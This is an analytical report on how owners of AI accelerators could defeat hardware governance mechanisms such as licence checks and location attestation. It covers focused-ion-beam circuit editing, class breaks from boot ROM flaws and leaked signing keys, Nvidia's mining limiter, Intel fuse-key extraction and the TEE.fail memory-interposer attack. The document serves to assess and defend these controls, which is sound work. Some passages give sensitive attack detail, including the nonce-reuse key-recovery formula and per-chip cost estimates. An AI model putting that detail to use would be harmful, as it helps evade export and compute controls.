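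Chip makers responded by covering the circuit with a mesh of sensor wires, which makes the chip erase its keys if the wires are cut. Attackers learned to get around the mesh with a focused ion beam (FIB). In 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky used acid, needles and a FIB to defeat a certified Infineon security chip. This took months, according to *How Hard Is It to Hack a Secure Chip?*, a blog post by the hardware wallet maker Tangem. Most of that time probably went into understanding the design, and an attacker can reuse that knowledge on the next chip, but must still open each chip, expose the right wire and place the needle on it.

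Probing is a poor way to unlock many chips. The finest wires in an accelerator lie under more than a dozen layers of metal, and a chip can't go back into a server while probe needles are resting on it. Probing is mainly useful for recovering a secret or learning enough to carry out another attack.

Circuit editing permanently changes a chip by using a focused ion beam to cut a wire inside it or add a new one, for example to fix the output of a licence check at "valid". If the edit works and the chip survives, it needs no equipment in the server and no further work after a restart, which would suit an owner of thousands of chips. The attacker has to locate the right wires only once, but must prepare and edit every chip.

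Whether a FIB is precise enough for a modern accelerator is disputed. Petrie argues that common machines, which use gallium ions, are too coarse for processes below 7 nanometres, but *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) describes a better machine that can cut to a precision of 5 nanometres. Process names such as "5-nanometre" and "3-nanometre" are also now marketing labels and a poor guide to the size of anything on the chip. The finest wires are more than 20 nanometres apart. Laying new wires is harder than cutting old ones. Anderson gives the precision for new material as a few tens of nanometres, about the spacing of the finest wires, so a new connection could easily touch its neighbour.

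### A forum estimate: under $1,000 per chip

The most specific public discussion of what a circuit edit would cost took place on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. *All of Yonatan Cale's Comments + Replies* collects his side of it. Cale had proposed putting the governance circuitry on the same piece of silicon as the GPU. People who had designed chips at Apple and Intel had told him that changing such circuitry without breaking the chip might be hard even for a state. He then learned from Jonathan H that companies sell circuit edits as a service, and asked what it would cost to edit all the chips in a data centre.

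Jonathan H's answer was probably less than $1,000 per chip. A FIB rents for $100 to $350 an hour, he wrote, one edit takes less than an hour, and preparing a single chip takes about a day. (His company sells protection against exactly this attack, so it benefits if people believe that edits are cheap.)

The rental price is sound and matches the University of Washington's rates. Older sources give lower prices. Anderson puts it at about $100 an hour, and *Deep dip teardown of tubeless insulin pump* (2017) found university machines from $50 an hour, though using them takes a lot of training. The thread also quotes $165 an hour for university staff to do the work, on top of the charge for machine time.

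The day of preparation comes from the RP2350 paper, in which the chip was being prepared for a process that would destroy it. Opening an accelerator so that it still works afterwards could take longer. Jonathan H cites no measurement for the edit time of under an hour, and there is none in the RP2350 work, because that team used the beam only to read the chip, not to rewire it.

The total looks somewhat low even on these assumptions. Eight hours of preparation at the university's staff rate would cost $1,320, excluding beam time. An attacker with salaried technicians could pay less. But even $2,000 would be a small fraction of an accelerator's price, so whether the edit would work matters more than its cost.

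Cale put that question to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and posted its answer, which pointed out that the RP2350 team had read data without modifying any circuits, and that the H100's transistors are much smaller and have a different shape. Jonathan H agreed but kept his estimate because edits use the same machine. He put the limit for gallium at about 7 nanometres and said that helium machines, at three to five times the price, could reach 1 or 2 nanometres. He would also work from the back of the chip, where few wires or protective layers are in the way, though he expected future designs that route power through the back to make this harder.

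TSMC makes the H100 on its 4N process, not on its 3-nanometre process as he said. The 4N process is a generation older and its wires are slightly farther apart, which helps his argument a little. He had taken the size of the smallest features from Claude as well.

The claim that editing more than 10,000 chips would be completely infeasible seems to have come from another participant, though it resembles Petrie's published view. The participant reasoned that a designer could scatter many copies of the licence check across the chip, and that an attacker would have to alter deeply buried wires all over it without damaging the layers above. The participant said this was based on general principle, not specific knowledge. In the thread, a user called jamesian, apparently Petrie, guessed only that accelerators have some persistent memory that is difficult to modify, and did not know whether it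 was on the same piece of silicon.

The optimistic and pessimistic estimates are for different chips. Jonathan H priced one edit, which might be enough for a chip with a single licence check. Petrie proposes thousands of independent checks, most of which an attacker would have to disable. With 10,000 checks, that would take more than 5,000 edits. At an hour each, they would occupy a machine continuously for about seven months and cost $1.8 million per chip at the university's rates. At a minute each, they would still take three and a half days. If every edit had a 99.9 per cent chance of leaving the chip working, fewer than one chip in a hundred would survive all 5,000. No chip with thousands of checks is on sale, so for now the single edit is the more relevant case.

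Jonathan H said that he was mentoring a research project to estimate the costs more accurately and promised its results within two or three months, but they do not seem to have appeared. Neither his estimate nor Petrie's analysis of possible attacks includes the share of edited chips that would still work, which may be the most important number.

### How far practice and automation could go

The cost of a per-device attack grows, by definition, with the number of chips. Physical attacks "do not scale" in this sense, as people often say, but it is much less clear that nobody could carry one out thousands of times.

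Once the IOActive team and Plin had developed their methods, much of the remaining work was preparing each chip, which factories are good at speeding up. A technician can put a tray of chips through an acid bath, and polishing machines can hold several at once.

Automation has also overcome obstacles that experts once took seriously. Anderson's group used to compare reading flash memory with an electron beam to reading a scraped-down manuscript with a blowlamp, which would destroy the text. In 2016 Franck Courbon, Skorobogatov and Chris Woods automated the electron-beam method, which can now recover a typical smartcard's entire memory with about half a dozen wrong bits. Zonenberg and colleagues note that video-game enthusiasts use free software to extract the contents of large numbers of old read-only memory chips. These chips are all much simpler than an accelerator, but the examples show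 that a slow laboratory technique can become routine.

The focused ion beam is harder to speed up because it works on one spot at a time. One machine running nonstop at three hours per chip would process about 2,900 chips a year. A state could buy more machines and train more operators, so this limits the pace of an operation but doesn't make it impossible.

The more serious limit is keeping the chips working. *Physical Attacks on Tamper Resistance* (2011) warns that invasive attacks can destroy the device, which matters far more to an attacker who needs the hardware than to one who wants a single key. An accelerator shares its package with stacks of memory, and technicians would have to remove the heat sink, expose the silicon, make the change and restore the cooling. For laser work through the back of chips with features below 65 nanometres, Anderson reports that attackers thin the silicon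 to between two and five micrometres. Silicon that thin breaks easily and spreads heat poorly. An edit through the back might need only a small thinned area, but a chip that passes a bench test could still fail after a month of training runs.

These limits affect some attacks much more than others. Circuit editing has to overcome all of them, whereas an add-on board that bypasses a separate security chip or briefly disturbs the power supply leaves the processor in its package and under its heat sink. If an accelerator is vulnerable to such a board, its owner has little reason to rent an ion beam for circuit editing.

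## Flaws and stolen keys that defeat every deployed chip

Every unit of a chip design has the same circuits, starts from the same boot ROM and trusts the same public keys, so an attack that works on one unit will usually work on the rest. Such attacks have defeated the security of whole generations of game consoles, phones and identity cards, as well as a limit that Nvidia put on what its graphics cards could compute.

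### Six routes to a class break

A flaw in the boot ROM lasts as long as the chip, since the maker can correct it only in later production runs, but it isn't necessarily easy to exploit. *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key*, from the Russian security company Positive Technologies, describes a permanent hardware flaw that let the company's researchers copy out the boot ROM of the management engine, a small computer inside Intel's chips with access to almost everything else on them. The researchers had trouble exploiting the flaw reliably because it depends on a race between hardware components at power-up. An attacker would face the same trouble on every chip, so attacking each additional chip can still take noticeable effort, even when all units share a permanent flaw.

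The maker can fix a flaw in ordinary firmware with an update, so the flaw has lasting value only if chips keep accepting the flawed version. Rollback protection makes a chip reject firmware below a minimum version number, but the chip typically raises that number only when it installs an update. Rollback protection alone therefore doesn't stop owners who never update from running the flawed firmware indefinitely, and these are the owners an authority worries about.

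An attacker with a stolen signing key doesn't need a flaw in the chip, because the chip correctly accepts a valid signature. The same thing can happen without theft if an employee signs something they shouldn't or a company ships products that trust the wrong key. In 2024 the firmware security company Binarly reported that manufacturers had sold hundreds of computer models that trusted a test key labelled "DO NOT TRUST", whose private half had leaked. According to Intel's *PKFail* (2024), the Intel products on Binarly's list had all reached the end of their supported life and would get no updates. A maker can switch to a new signing key only if its chips can be made to reject the old one, which is difficult when the old key's fingerprint is stored in fuses.

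Some designs put the same secret in every chip because that is simpler than managing millions of different ones. The ion-beam readout of the RP2350, which costs about $1,460, is a per-device attack when each chip has its own key, but it would be a class break at the same price if every chip shared one.

Faults in cryptography can expose a signing key that nobody has stolen. Sony's PlayStation 3 accepted only software that Sony had signed, using a scheme in which every signature needs a new secret random number, *k*. Sony's signing software used the same *k* each time. Take two messages with fingerprints *z*₁ and *z*₂ and signatures (*r*, *s*₁) and (*r*, *s*₂). Anyone can then calculate, modulo a public number,

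*k* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂) / (*s*₁ − *s*₂)

and from that the private key, *d* = (*s*₁*k* − *z*₁) / *r*.

A group called fail0verflow demonstrated this in December 2010. A licensing authority would run the same risk on a larger scale. It might sign millions of licences, and one repeated *k* would give its signing key to whoever compared the two licences. (Newer schemes avoid the problem by calculating *k* from the message and the private key.)

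The fault can also be in how the chip checks the signature. A signature covers a short fingerprint of the firmware, so the chip is safe only if nobody can produce different firmware with the same fingerprint. In February 2025 Google reported that AMD processors used an insecure fingerprint method to check microcode, the internal code that defines how a processor carries out some instructions. Attackers could therefore load malicious microcode, as the security blog Unmitigated Risk recounts in a history of such failures. They did not need AMD's signing key, which was never exposed.

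The sixth route is a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture.

Spreading a governance mechanism across a chip doesn't protect it against most of these routes. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares three designs for metering what a chip computes. The first sends all the chip's traffic through one "guarantee processor", which Ansari considers a single point of failure. The second, Petrie's, uses thousands of small licence-checking blocks, which would make ion-beam editing laborious. But the blocks all have the same circuit and presumably trust the same keys, so a stolen signing key or a flaw in the circuit would defeat every block on every chip. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which supposedly separate protections fail together because they share a design, a key or an assumption. The third design reuses the performance counters of current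 GPUs. Firmware can reach those counters, so a firmware flaw might be enough to defeat it.

### Backdoors from the supply chain

A backdoor that reaches every unit can be very small. In 2015 the network equipment company Juniper found unauthorised code in the operating system of its firewalls. Someone had replaced a constant in the random number generator about three years earlier, which let them decrypt customers' traffic. A change to hardware can be just as hard to find. In 2013 a team led by Georg Becker showed how a manufacturer could weaken a processor's random number generator by altering the impurities in a few transistors, without changing the wiring.

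The best-documented long-running backdoor was in cipher machines. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss manufacturer, and sold weakened machines to more than a hundred governments. The full story came out only in 2020. But Crypto AG's owners wanted the backdoor, while the designer of a governed AI chip would try to keep one out. A state that wanted to weaken the licence check would therefore have to infiltrate the supply chain and then wait, perhaps for years, for the altered chips to go on sale.

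Makers also build in powerful functions for their own engineers, which can serve as backdoors if an outsider gets the credentials. Positive Technologies points to a diagnostic module that Intel uses to investigate hardware failures. When the module runs, the management engine skips the step that normally hides each chip's root secrets. The researchers call this a real backdoor, but they have never seen the module and are describing what it could do. For a governance mechanism, it matters who can sign such a module, because anyone who can has a class break available at any time.

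### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, 2021–2022

The closest commercial precedent for a usage limit on GPUs is Nvidia's attempt to stop people from mining cryptocurrency on gaming cards. In early 2021 a miner could earn about $15 a day from one RTX 3090, and professionals were buying cards by the pallet, according to *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021). Nvidia responded by giving the new RTX 3060, which went on sale on 25 February, software that recognised the calculations used to mine Ethereum and halved the card's speed.

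Smith and Cutress saw the danger of a class break a week before the launch. Miners would have to hack only one driver (the software through which a computer controls the card), and everyone could then use it. Nvidia spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo replied that the limiter relied on more than the driver. He said a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented its removal, as quoted in The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Clarifies That GeForce RTX Cryptocurrency Mining Limiter Goes beyond Drivers*. XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked* reports that Nvidia also said owners could not restore mining speed by returning to an older driver.

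The limiter lasted less than a month. In March Nvidia accidentally released a test driver, version 470.05, without the full limiter code. Miners didn't have to hack anything, because the driver was genuine and passed the handshake. Nvidia's fix covered only new cards, which from mid-May shipped with a requirement for driver 466.27 or later (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*). Smith guessed that Nvidia had blown fuses in the new chips to make them reject older card firmware, and that the newer firmware rejected older drivers. The leaked driver was older than 466.27 but had a higher version number, so a simple comparison of version numbers would have let it through. Owners of existing cards could keep using the leaked driver indefinitely.

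Nvidia then extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which began shipping in late May. Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the limiter again did not apply to cards people had already bought. In the quarter to 1 August, cards with the limiter made up over 80 per cent of Nvidia's shipments of gaming GPUs from that generation, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results*.

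The next break came from NiceHash, a mining software company. In August 2021 it announced software that recovered 70 per cent of a limited card's mining speed, and in May 2022 it reached 100 per cent on all but two models (TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* also mentions an independent test that confirmed the result). Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reports that the remaining two, which had a revised limiter, soon reached 90 per cent. Each additional user only had to download the software, without opening the computer, although the full unlock worked only on Windows at first and most dedicated miners were thought to use Linux.

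Nvidia did not publish the number of cards exposed. In a post that The Cryptonomist reproduced, NiceHash boasted of freeing computing power for "millions of people". Nvidia responded with driver 512.95, which restored the limiter for anyone who installed it, but Notebookcheck's *Nvidia's latest Game Ready 512.95 driver restores LHR crypto mining limiter* warned that the fix was not foolproof. In October 2022, a month after Ethereum stopped using mining, Nvidia quietly dropped the limiter. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* measured a rise from 75 to 103 million calculations a second on an RTX 3080 Ti with the new driver.

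The episode is strongest as evidence about AI chip limits that depend on the workload. Nvidia's software had to distinguish a forbidden calculation from legitimate ones, and miners could look for ways to make the forbidden one harder to recognise. An offline licence check is much simpler because it only has to decide whether a signature is valid. The accidental release is a broader concern, because any mechanism that accepts the maker's signed software will accept it even when the maker has made a mistake. Still, the limiter held miners below full speed on most new cards for about a year, even though they had a daily cash incentive to defeat it.

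### The certificates stolen from Nvidia

While the limiter was still in force, an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network. Nvidia discovered the intrusion on 23 February 2022. The group claimed to have taken a terabyte of data and demanded that Nvidia remove the limiter from all RTX 30-series cards, and later that it also release its drivers as open source. When Nvidia did not comply, the group published some of the data, including two code-signing certificates and their private keys.

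Windows uses such certificates to decide whether a driver comes from a company it trusts. Nvidia's two had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with sufficiently old certificates so that old hardware would keep working. Within days, researchers found hacking tools and other malware signed in Nvidia's name. Because Windows did the checking, Windows PCs were exposed even if they had no Nvidia card. Microsoft pointed administrators to a policy setting that could restrict which Nvidia drivers a machine would load. Home users, who rarely change such settings, had to wait for Microsoft to block the certificates more widely.

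None of this gave the thieves control of a GPU's firmware. Nvidia's GPUs check their most sensitive firmware against a different key, and no public evidence shows that its private half leaked. An attacker with the published certificates could get Windows to load a driver, but could not make a card accept altered firmware, turn off the limiter inside the card or learn any chip's device key. The certificates also would not let an attacker forge an operating licence, provided the authority signed licences with its own key.

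The theft shows that a major AI chip company could lose private signing keys to a group whose known members included teenagers. Lapsus$ also took source code and internal documents, which can help someone look for flaws. NiceHash announced its full unlock about ten weeks later, but no public evidence connects the two events.

### A boot ROM flaw in the Tegra X1

Nintendo's Switch console runs on the Tegra X1, a processor that Nvidia introduced in 2015. The chip has a recovery mode in which its boot ROM accepts commands over USB, so that technicians can load software onto a blank device. In April 2018, Kate Temkin of the hacking group ReSwitched published a flaw in this mode. The boot ROM copied incoming data into memory without properly limiting the amount. An attacker who sent too much data could overwrite the processor's record of what to do next and run their own code before the chip checked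 any signatures.

Nintendo had sold nearly 18 million Switches by the end of March 2018, and every one was vulnerable. The attack took a USB connection and a few seconds. Users had to repeat it after each full restart, but people soon sold small plug-in devices that performed it. Nintendo used fuses to prevent owners from going back to old system software, but the console checked the fuses later in the start-up sequence than the flaw, so the attacker's code could skip the check.

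The Tegra X1 can store small corrections to its boot ROM in fuses, but the factory locks those fuses before shipping the device. Nintendo could therefore fix the flaw only in new consoles. The first fixed consoles appeared in mid-2018, and a revised processor followed in 2019. Nvidia said that its GPUs and newer Tegra chips did not have the flaw. Consoles made before the fix remain vulnerable. Nintendo can still ban modified consoles from its online service, just as a verifier can refuse to deal with a chip it no longer trusts.

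Pirates then fell back on a per-device attack. In 2020 a group called Team Xecuter sold an add-on board for the corrected consoles that disturbed the processor's power supply during start-up. Buyers had to open the console and solder the board inside. Hobbyists later built a version around a microcontroller that costs a few dollars. After the boot ROM was fixed, attacking each console therefore took a cheap board and careful soldering instead of a USB cable. This is a real obstacle for a teenager with one console, but a much smaller one for an organisation with technicians and a warehouse.

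### One Intel key that protected all the others

The standard defence against class breaks is to give every chip its own secret. Intel did so for SGX, a feature that lets a program run in an isolated "enclave" and prove to a remote verifier that it is running on a genuine Intel processor. The processor derives the keys for this from secrets that Intel burns into its fuses. Intel encrypts the secrets first to protect them from anyone who reads the fuses.

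Each chip *i* has a different secret, *K*ᵢ. Its fuses hold *C*ᵢ = Encrypt(*W*, *K*ᵢ), where *W* is the Global Wrapping Key, a 128-bit key in the processor's own circuitry. When the chip needs its secret, it computes Decrypt(*W*, *C*ᵢ). *W* is the same for every chip in a family.

Mark Ermolov, a researcher affiliated with Positive Technologies, attacked the scheme in two stages. In August 2024 he announced that he had extracted one of the fuse secrets from an Intel chip. Intel (2024) replied that he had the secret only in encrypted form, and that even a decrypted key would apply only to that one machine. Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* agreed that the encrypted keys were useless to an attacker and noted that Ermolov did not dispute this. On 31 March 2026 Ermolov announced that he had extracted the Global Wrapping Key itself from a Gemini Lake processor.

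Intel (2026) calls this a claim and says it affects Gemini Lake and its successor, Gemini Lake Refresh, where they use SGX. Intel's announcement lists three lines of inexpensive Pentium and Celeron processors but gives no number of units. Intel did assign the flaw an official vulnerability number, credit Ermolov with the research and classify the flaw as "Use of Default Cryptographic Key", a category that only makes sense if many chips share the key.

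The attack still requires some work on each chip, because someone who has *W* must also obtain *C*ᵢ from each machine whose identity they want. Ermolov gained access by using flaws dating back as far as 2017 to put the processor into a debugging state that Intel reserves for its own engineers. Intel stresses that this requires physical access, outdated firmware and a machine whose manufacturer failed to lock part of its memory. In chip governance, the owner controls the first two conditions and may control the third, so they are less reassuring than they are for a company that looks after its own computers. Obtaining the wrapping key is therefore a class break of one layer, and the attacker has to defeat only the layer below it chip by chip.

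Intel's remedy is mostly advice. In the revised advisory, which it first issued for a related flaw (Intel, 2022), Intel tells manufacturers to turn on protection against old firmware and says there will be no additional mitigations for these chips. Intel has also changed its attestation service so the record for the first affected chip version refers to the advisory, a change it calls informational. A verifier who notices the reference can decide to stop trusting those processors. No update can restore the processors' security, because updates can't rewrite their fuses.

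No one has publicly demonstrated the same attack on Intel's server processors, and Intel says that TDX, its newer technology for protecting whole virtual machines on servers, is unaffected. Positive Technologies found a similar arrangement outside SGX, in Intel's management engine, where the secrets differ from chip to chip but a single Fuse Encryption Key protects them on every chip in a generation. The researchers recovered that key for two generations. They blame a firmware decision to store it in a less secure mode, when the secure mode would apparently have worked just as well. Intel's *Fuse Encryption Key* (2025) repeated the company's earlier analysis of the researchers' claims.

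The management engine case also shows why a patch can't make a chip secure again once its root secret has leaked. Intel derives working keys from the root secret *K*ᵢ and a security version number, roughly key = *f*(*K*ᵢ, version). If attackers steal a working key, Intel can fix the flaw and raise the version, which gives the chip new keys. But an attacker who has *K*ᵢ can calculate the key for any version, including versions Intel hasn't issued yet.

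Encrypting the fuses is one defence against the ion-beam readout of the RP2350. The two Intel cases suggest that it helps much less when every chip has the same key, because an attacker has to find that key only once.

### How often roots of trust fail

Several other widely sold roots of trust have had public breaks that affected whole product families:

| Product and weakness | Years from release to public break | What shared the weakness | Could the maker patch it? |
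|---|---|---|---|
| Sony PlayStation 3: repeated random number exposed a signing key | 4 (2006–2010) | All consoles then on sale | Partly; consoles that kept old firmware stayed open |
| Apple iPhone: boot ROM flaw known as checkm8 | 8 for the oldest chip, 2 for the newest (2011–2019) | iPhone 4S to iPhone X, and related devices | No |
| Infineon security chips: weak key generation known as ROCA | About 5 (2012–2017) | RSA keys made by the flawed software in ID cards, PCs and security tokens | Partly; some devices took an update, others needed replacing |
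| AMD processors: insecure check on microcode | About 8 (2017–2025) | Several generations | Yes |
| Intel management engine: shared Fuse Encryption Key | About 9 (2016–2025) | One key for each chip generation | No |

ROCA was only partly a class break, because an attacker still had to attack each key separately. Infineon's software chose secret numbers with a recognisable structure, which made the keys far easier to work out. The discoverers, mainly at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, estimated that breaking a common 2,048-bit key would take $20,000 to $40,000 of rented computing. If 10,000 AI chips had device keys with this flaw, recovering them all would cost $200 million to $400 million, but would not require physical access to any chip. Estonia still had to renew certificates on hundreds of thousands of identity cards, because a state can't rely on signatures that can be forged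 for tens of thousands of dollars.

The table includes only products that someone has publicly broken, so it does not show that a root of trust survives for two to nine years. It would look the same whether five of five comparable products had been broken, which would make failure practically certain, or five of a hundred, a failure rate of 5 per cent. Famous breaks also involve famous products, which attract more attackers than most.

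Secret breaks are missing as well. For decades, Crypto AG's customers would have listed its machines as intact. A more ordinary example is the Tegra X1 flaw, which at least three groups could use to break into every Switch before the flaw became public. ReSwitched and fail0verflow had found it independently, and fail0verflow was waiting to publish. Team Xecuter was preparing a commercial product based on it.

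We can't assume these two errors cancel out, because nobody knows the size of either. The table is more useful as evidence of what happens after a break. When the flaw was in silicon or a root secret had leaked, the units already sold stayed broken.

### Data-centre GPUs and management controllers since 2025

Nobody seems to have published a boot ROM flaw or a leaked firmware signing key for a current data-centre GPU. The most striking recent attacks on Nvidia hardware use rowhammer, in which a program reads certain rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in April 2026 three teams used rowhammer on Nvidia's Ampere-generation cards to take over the computers containing them. One team caused 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an RTX 6000.

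We can infer little about governed chips from these results so far. The tested cards are consumer and workstation models that use a different type of memory from the H100. A chip's owner also gains nothing by breaking into the host computer, because they already control it. Rowhammer would matter if a chip kept its licence status or operation counter in ordinary memory, where flipping the right bit could change it. The vulnerable bits differ from one memory chip to the next, but software can search for them automatically, so repeating the attack on each chip would take mostly machine time.

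Management controllers have had more directly relevant flaws. A management controller is a small computer on the server's board that starts, monitors and updates the rest of the machine, and one supplier's firmware often runs on servers from many manufacturers. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed that attackers could log in without a password to controllers running widely used firmware from AMI. This was an urgent problem for data centres, but it would not help a server's owner, who already has the password. Around the same time, Nvidia patched a flaw in its eight-GPU Hopper systems that let an administrator of the server's controller also take over the separate controller on the GPU board. An owner could use this flaw to gain access that Nvidia did not intend the server's administrator to have.

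Flaws in the signature check are the most useful to an owner. In January 2025 the server maker Supermicro fixed a flaw that let an administrator install altered firmware on its management controllers. The firmware file contained a table of the parts that the signature covered. An attacker could supply a false table, so that the controller checked the original parts but ran the altered ones. In September Binarly reported a way around the fix and a second flaw of the same kind that also defeated the controller's hardware root of trust. Supermicro issued another update, but an owner who wanted to keep the flaws could decline to install it.

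## How one extracted device key can stand in for many chips

Even when every chip has its own device key, an attacker can use one stolen key to impersonate a whole fleet if the verifier (the server that checks the chips' signed messages) is too lax. The number of false claims the verifier accepts depends on the exact rule it uses to check messages.

### One stolen key in a fleet of 1,000

Suppose a company has registered 1,000 AI chips at a data centre in Malaysia, and the verifier expects a signed location reply for each of them every day. The company extracts the device key from one chip without damaging it, copies the key onto an ordinary computer in Malaysia and ships all 1,000 chips to China. Every reply from that computer is then a false claim that a chip is still in Malaysia.

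If the verifier accepts any reply with a valid certificate from the maker, all 1,000 false claims succeed, and the company could even claim to have 5,000 chips.

Now suppose the verifier has a list of the 1,000 identities and accepts one reply a day from each. The computer can make only one false claim a day, and the verifier can see that the other 999 chips are missing. If the verifier had the list but didn't limit replies, it would accept the same registered identity 1,000 times. If it limited replies but had no list, the company would still need 1,000 keys, but it could take them from broken chips sold as scrap, or destroy cheap older models to extract their keys. With both, the company needs the key of each chip it has moved, and each of those chips has to work afterwards.

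Anonymous group signatures prevent a verifier from counting chips. Each chip in the group has its own private key, but one public key verifies all their signatures, and a signature doesn't reveal which chip made it. Intel used such a scheme, EPID, in early versions of SGX so that nobody could track individual PCs. A verifier can't tell whether 1,000 replies came from 1,000 chips or were all signed with one extracted key, so that key can support 1,000 false claims. EPID also has an option that gives each key a fixed pseudonym with a particular verifier. A verifier that counts pseudonyms would accept only one of the false claims, although the extracted key could come from any chip in the group.

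| Verifier's rule | False claims from one stolen key | Keys needed to hide 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Any certificate from the maker | 1,000 | 1 |
| Registered identities, without counting | 1,000 | 1 |
| Registered identities, one reply each | 1 | 1,000, from the hidden chips themselves |
| Anonymous group signatures | 1,000 | 1 |
| Group signatures with countable pseudonyms | 1 | 1,000, from any chips in the group |

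Under a rule that counts registered identities, hiding *N* chips from a location check takes *N* key extractions. An authority that has been using a looser rule can switch to this one by changing only its own server. If the chips have ordinary certificates, its old logs will also show one identity answering repeatedly, though this would not be visible in logs of anonymous signatures.

An owner can evade the count without extracting any keys by reporting chips as broken and then moving them. To prevent this, the authority would have to collect any chip reported broken or watch it being destroyed.

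### A registry that the owner can't control

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a working registry for server processors. An organisation signs a certificate for the permanent identifier of each processor it owns. When a processor sends an attestation, the verifier checks that the attestation's identifier matches one of those certificates. An attacker who extracts a key from a processor at home can't use it to impersonate a machine in the organisation's data centre, because the maker's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from.

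The check adds about five milliseconds to each verification, and registering a processor takes about seven. At that speed, one computer could register 100,000 chips in about 12 minutes. The organisation can also revoke a certificate without waiting for the processor's maker. Intel has proposed a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its processors.

But Sakurai assumes that the attacker can't touch the registered machines and that the organisation wants the registry to be accurate. In chip governance, the owner is the attacker and has physical access to every registered chip. The registry still rejects keys from unregistered chips, but only the count limits what the owner can do with keys from registered ones. The exporter or the authority would also have to maintain the registry, ideally starting at the factory.

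### A licence check has no key to steal

Offline licensing avoids the problem of stolen device keys if the chip checks licences with a public key, as in Petrie's design. The identifier that ties a licence to one chip does not need to be secret either.

The identifier has to be permanent. If an owner could give 1,000 chips the same identifier, one licence would cover them all, and the authority would see only one customer renewing on time. To do this, the owner would have to change the identifier inside each chip or find a firmware flaw that changes it on all of them, and an extracted device key would not be enough for either.

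### TEE.fail and the price of an attestation key

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that steals keys from servers by watching their memory. Their earlier attack, WireTap, worked on servers with older DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail extended it to DDR5, which current servers use.

The equipment consists of an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot, and a connected instrument that records the signals. Earlier research put the cost at about $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built their setup for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons.

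The interposer records only encrypted data, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same memory address always encrypts to the same ciphertext. To sign a message, the processor first fills a table in memory. It then works through a secret random number, *k*, a few bits at a time, and looks up a table entry for each piece. The researchers recorded each entry's encrypted form, then recovered *k* by watching which entries the processor read back. Anyone who knows *k* and has the signature can calculate the private key, as with Sony's PlayStation 3, and here a single signature was enough.

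The team had to modify the server's operating system so that the relevant data was stored on the one memory module they were monitoring. A remote attacker would find that difficult, but a server's owner can install any operating system they like.

On a fifth-generation Intel Xeon, Chuang and colleagues extracted the Provisioning Certification Key, which the processor uses to certify its other attestation keys. Intel rated the machine as fully up to date at the time. On an AMD Zen 5 server, they extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptography library, running in a protected virtual machine. This showed that the protection fails on AMD too, but the researchers did not obtain the key that identifies the AMD processor. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable and the Xeon 6 as the platforms the work covers.

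With the Intel key, an attacker can create as many new attestation keys as they like, all with valid certificates. A verifier that counted attestation keys would accept 1,000 false claims from one stolen key. It has to count processors by their permanent identifiers, which appear in Intel's own certificates and which the attacker can't change.

Counting identities forces the owner to repeat the extraction, but doesn't make each repetition time-consuming. The attack takes about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer whose company relies on this technology. That presumably excludes building the interposer and preparing the server. At 15 minutes each, extracting keys from 1,000 processors would take one technician 250 hours, or a little over six working weeks.

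Extraction may not require physical work. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The attack first runs the attacker's code on the small security processor inside the chip, then exploits a flaw in the fuse controller to read the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. Each chip has a different secret, so an attacker would still need one extraction per chip to fool a verifier that counts identities. But an owner who can run a program on 1,000 servers can collect 1,000 keys almost as easily as one, which makes this a class break in practice.

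### What TEE.fail implied for Nvidia's GPUs

Nvidia's GPUs have their own attestation. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the factory fuses an identity key into each GPU. Nvidia's confidential computing also needs a host processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's equivalent, SEV. A remote customer relies on protected software on that processor to confirm that the GPU belongs to the same machine.

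Chuang and colleagues forged the host processor's report and then presented a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, without extracting any Nvidia key. Two applications, one of them a front end for a large language model, passed Nvidia's attestation while their workloads ran without any protection.

A governance scheme that attested workloads in this way would have the same weakness. The GPU's signature would be genuine, but the authority would be wrong about which machine the signature came from and what that machine was running. One GPU could perhaps provide attestations for many machines that had no attested GPU, unless the verifier noticed that the attestations all came from the same GPU.

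Location verification would be directly exposed to TEE.fail if the host processor signed the reply, but not if the GPU did, because nobody has shown that an interposer can read an Nvidia GPU's device key. The H100's memory is inside the same package as the GPU die, so there is no slot for an interposer.

Neither processor maker plans a fix. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are out of scope and that it does not plan mitigations. Intel also considers the attack out of scope, and according to Chuang and colleagues it has indicated that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption on existing processors. Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for cloud customers, who can rely on the provider to guard the building, but in chip governance it leaves out the main adversary.

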